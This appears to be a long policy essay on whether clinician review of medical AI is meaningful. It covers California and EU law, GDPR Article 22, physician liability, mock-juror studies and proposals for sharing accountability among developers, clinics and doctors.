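The law doesn't require insurers to measure how good their doctors' review is. Insurers must periodically review how their software performs, but they don't have to plant errors or re-examine a sample of denials to see what their doctors miss. A doctor could open every record, spend two minutes on it and still approve most of the software's mistakes. The law also can't regulate the health plans of many employers that pay for their workers' care themselves, because federal law governs those plans.

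California lets insurers approve care automatically. That makes sense when a wrong denial is the main danger to the patient. In prescribing, the danger is often a wrong approval, so a similar law for chatbots that renew prescriptions would have to require review of approvals.

### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the companies that develop high-risk AI and the hospitals that use it. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Atiku and colleagues summarise, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system when necessary.

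Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires hospitals to assign oversight of high-risk AI systems to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities by Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026). Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

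Together these articles come closer than the FDA's conditions to requiring a substantive review. They cover most of the four conditions for meaningful oversight, but Article 26 doesn't mention time. A regulator could interpret "necessary support" to include enough time. But a hospital that gave a doctor one minute for each renewal could reply that she was trained and had full authority to reject them.

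The Act also relies on reviewers being aware of automation bias. That awareness may not help much, since ChatGPT's errors still misled the doctors with AI training in the Pakistani trial. A hospital could teach every reviewer about the bias and document the training without knowing whether it made the reviewers better at catching errors.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by her face. With limited exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. The Act has no similar rule for a diagnosis or a prescription.

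These duties don't apply yet. The EU had planned to start enforcing them in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as emergency patient triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices. Hospitals may need the extra time, since Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

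Many note-writing tools will stay outside these rules even then. Atiku and colleagues explain that software becomes high-risk if it qualifies as a medical device that needs an assessment by an outside body, not merely because it writes clinical text. A scribe that only turns a conversation into a note often won't qualify, but one that also suggests a diagnosis may.

Drawing the line here is questionable, because a plain note can also do harm. If an AI scribe invents an instruction to start aspirin, as one did at UC Davis, the next clinician to open the record could act on it without knowing that software made it up.

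### When human involvement counts

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are narrower for decisions that use health data, which generally need the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

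Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, a company can't avoid Article 22 just by having someone approve every decision. The guidelines say that the person's involvement must be more than "a token gesture", and that she needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the software's result without influencing it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

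The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks used when deciding whom to lend to. The court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. A patient could make a similar argument about an AI's recommendation that a doctor nearly always follows.

Article 22 fits the renewal clinic's problem best of all these rules, because whether it applies depends on what the reviewer does. But a patient would have trouble proving that her doctor had only pressed a button. The agreement rate wouldn't be enough to prove this, and the clinic holds the better evidence, such as review times and a log of whether the doctor opened the transcript.

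| Rule | Is a person's presence enough? | Must the checking work? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's fourth condition | The software must also give her what she needs to check it | No, checking only has to be possible |
| California's SB 1120 | No, she must consider the patient's history before a denial | Nobody has to measure it |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No, the design must allow effective oversight | The system must make it possible |
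| AI Act, Article 26 | No, she needs competence, training, authority and support | Nobody has to measure it |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No, she must have real influence on the decision | She must be able to change the result, but can still miss errors |

### The doctor's name on the decision

None of these rules settles who pays when a patient is harmed. A hospital can comply with all of them and still treat a patient carelessly. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* (Madeira, Águas and colleagues, 2026) says that in Europe, complying with regulations may inform a court's view of the care but doesn't determine it.

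Suppose the woman on lisinopril and spironolactone is hospitalized with a dangerously high potassium level. The developer's chatbot left out her remark about the water pill, the clinic gave the doctor one minute to review the request, and the doctor approved the renewal. The developer, the clinic and the doctor all contributed to the injury, but only the doctor's name is on the prescription.

In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors, said that the physician "should be held accountable for any harms that occur" from using AI (quoted in Ashoo). The Federation acknowledged that a physician may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but said she must still interpret the output and justify her decision. The statement is a policy and not a law, though the boards that control doctors'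 licences may follow it. Utah's promise not to discipline Doctronic's named prescribers is an exception to this approach.

The Federation's position makes sense if the physician can find out whether the AI is right. A surgeon who relies on a blood test is responsible for what she does with the result, even though she can't explain the analyser's chemistry either. But the laboratory tests its analysers against samples with known values, and the surgeon can usually have the test repeated if the result surprises her. The renewal doctor may have no comparable evidence about the chatbot and no time to repeat its interview.

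Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in The BMJ that clinician review shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to clinicians, making them the final guarantors of systems they didn't build and often can't inspect. This review rests on what they call the "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients and reliably correct the AI as well. They also point out that regulators treat AI that reads scans as a medical device but leave many hospitals' own risk scores and general-purpose chatbots in primary care unregulated. The clinician may therefore be the only check on the least tested software.

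The FDA's fourth condition shows how responsibility can shift from the developer to the clinician. Because the clinician can review the advice, the developer doesn't have to show the FDA that the software is safe before selling it. American courts also usually let makers of prescription drugs and devices meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor. An AI developer could try a similar defence by pointing to a line on the screen that tells clinicians to verify everything. Its success would depend on the state and on whether the court treated the software as a product.

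Still, developers can remain responsible when a doctor takes on some of the responsibility. A patient can sue both, and doctors had a duty to check prescriptions long before AI. The BMJ argument is strongest where the doctor's review replaces a test that someone else would otherwise have to do.

### The moral crumple zone

In her 2019 essay *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a person working with an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This can happen to a doctor who reviews an AI's work. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the system's reputation at the person's expense.

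One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing. They lost control, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but blaming only them leaves out the role of the automation, which had reduced their practice and then returned control to them at a very difficult moment.

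The renewal doctor is in a similar position if she sees only the summary. She has the legal power to reject the renewal but no fact that would lead her to use it. But if the full transcript was one click away, and she had five minutes and never opened it, then she had real control and it is fair to blame her, though the developer should still fix the chatbot. A hospital could use Atiku and colleagues' test for oversight asymmetry to find out which position its doctors are in before anyone is harmed.

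### How mock jurors judge a missed diagnosis

Experiments suggest that blame depends on whether the doctor and the AI agreed. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues gave more than 1,300 adults a short account of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In some versions, no AI was involved. In others, an AI had also missed the problem, or had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

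| What participants read | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it, the radiologist didn't | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. For the brain bleed, participants were 23 percentage points more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had contradicted a correct AI than if both had missed it. When the AI was also wrong, participants sided with the patient about as often as when there was no AI.

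This gives doctors a reason to agree with the AI when they are unsure. A radiologist who makes the same mistake as the AI faces about the usual risk of losing a lawsuit, while one who wrongly overrules it faces a higher risk. Participants who also learned how often the AI made errors tended to be more lenient towards the radiologist. A hospital that knows how often its AI raises false alarms could therefore protect doctors who have good reason to overrule it.

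An earlier experiment found a similar advantage in accepting standard advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants considered physicians who accepted its advice less liable than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, physicians who rejected the advice gained no similar protection.

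Renewing a familiar blood pressure drug is very standard medical advice. If real jurors think the same way, approving the chatbot's renewal would look reasonable in court, and the approval could do more to protect the doctor from liability than to protect the patient from harm.

The public also cares about how the doctor worked with the AI. Researchers at the University of Cambridge, with colleagues in Canada and Australia, ran two studies of how people react to hospitals after a patient is harmed. People were more likely to hold the hospital responsible, complain and consider legal action when AI was involved than when only a physician was. They reacted less strongly when they saw the physician as actively working with the AI rather than simply relying on it.

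This could encourage hospitals to give doctors time for real review, but also to make the review look thorough. Hospitals would spend less on a statement that "your doctor carefully considered the AI's findings" than on five more minutes per patient, and the public can't easily tell whether a review was real or only looked thorough.

The participants all judged short written scenarios. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, get instructions from a judge and argue with each other before they decide, and many malpractice claims settle without reaching a jury. The experiments are therefore better evidence about what people find blameworthy than about what courts will award. But hospitals and doctors may act on what they expect a jury to think, so these attitudes can affect care even if no case comes to trial.

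Madeira and colleagues describe this effect in psychiatry. A psychiatrist may feel equally exposed legally whether she departs from a risk score without writing down why or follows it and the patient is harmed. They cite an Italian survey of 254 psychiatrists, most of whom reported practising defensively because of legal pressure. The survey wasn't about AI, but it shows that doctors change their behaviour before anyone sues.

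### Sharing the liability

Madeira and colleagues propose dividing accountability according to who controlled the cause of the harm and could have prevented it. Developers would answer for the software's design, testing and documentation, and for foreseeable misuse. Hospitals would answer for choosing the software, testing it locally, training staff, fitting it into their work and monitoring it. Clinicians would answer for their judgment about the patient in front of them.

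In the lisinopril case, the developer would have to explain why its chatbot leaves out things patients mention in passing, and say whether it knew about the problem. The clinic would have to justify a pace of sixty renewals an hour. The doctor would have to explain why she didn't open the transcript, though her share of the responsibility would be small if she had no access to one.

How liability is divided also affects who has a reason to fix the problem. Suppose the developer could correct the chatbot's fault for $200,000, and the correction would prevent ten injuries that cost $100,000 each. The correction is worth making because it prevents $1 million of harm. But if doctors and their insurers pay for all the injuries, the developer gains nothing from it except protection for its reputation. If the developer must pay more than 20% of the injury costs, it saves money by making the correction.

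Fixed percentages can weaken the incentive to prevent harm. If a clinic always pays 30% of the damage, it saves only 30 cents for each dollar of harm it prevents, so it may refuse to spend 50 cents on longer reviews that would prevent a dollar of harm. The approach of Madeira and colleagues could avoid this, because a court would ask what each party could have prevented. But cases would take longer and cost more, because each party's experts would blame the other two.

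European law has moved partway towards holding developers liable. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. A patient doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused her harm. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect if the company refuses or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. When a defect and another person's mistake together cause the harm, the company still owes the patient full compensation. So a developer couldn't reduce what it owes the woman by showing that her doctor should have caught the error.

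The directive doesn't help a patient if the software worked as intended but the hospital used it badly. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but in 2025 it listed the proposal for withdrawal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient who blames the clinic's schedule must therefore rely on her own country's negligence law.

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that US medical provider groups responded to an FDA discussion paper by asking the agency to put more responsibility on developers, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The providers have an obvious interest in this argument, but it is mostly right about faults in the software, because a developer can test a chatbot on thousands of interviews while a doctor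 sees one at a time. But the developer is much less able to know that a clinic has cut its review time to a minute.

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), whose members work on health information systems, wants oversight to begin well before the doctor sees an output. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* divide the human in the loop into four "loops":

- Design: clinicians and patients help to build and refine the tool.
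- Clinical: clinicians accept, change or override its output.
- Governance: the organisation decides which tools to use and what evidence it needs.
- Learning: someone monitors the tool, audits it and takes responsibility when it changes.

AMIA states that "clinician checks output" is not enough, because clinicians have limited information during a visit and are trained in medicine, not computing. It also wants consistent federal law instead of different rules in each state, and it wants people to review an AI's explanations instead of leaving that entirely to another AI.

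The proposal is less consistent about risk. AMIA would reserve the strictest regulation for autonomous systems and says that people generally see tools with a clinician in the loop as lower risk. Those tools are lower risk only if the clinician can catch the errors. A regulator that applied AMIA's distinction mechanically would treat a tool as lower risk because its developer had added an approval button, even though AMIA calls that kind of review inadequate. AMIA also asks policymakers to test how people and AI work together and then clarify who is accountable, but it doesn't say how they should divide the cost of an injury.

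### The case for one accountable clinician

When liability is shared, the patient may find that nobody takes responsibility. The developer may send her to the clinic, the clinic may blame the software, and the doctor may say she only approved what she saw. If one clinician answers for the decision, the patient knows who should explain what happened and arrange her treatment. That clinician can also refuse to use a tool she considers unsafe, and a medical board can take away her licence, a penalty it can't impose on a chatbot.

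Accountability may also make people check more carefully, as it seems to have done for the three physicians who reviewed chronic-disease reports. It can motivate a doctor to open a transcript, but only if one exists. The juror experiments suggest that it could instead lead her to agree with the AI to protect herself.

In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) ask when an AI becomes so well tested and widely available that a professional should be expected to use it. After that point, a doctor could be blamed for ignoring the AI as well as for trusting it. The paper offers a way to think about this question but no data on when courts will start to expect doctors to use AI.

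Much of the case for one accountable clinician concerns who should explain, decide and follow up, which doesn't require her to pay for everyone else's mistakes. A hospital could name one doctor for each patient, accept liability for the whole service, and recover money from the developer when the software was at fault. The woman would have one person to talk to and one organisation to claim from. The hospital would also have a financial reason to find out how many errors its reviewers miss. It could change the schedule and the software contract, which the doctor with sixty renewals usually can't.
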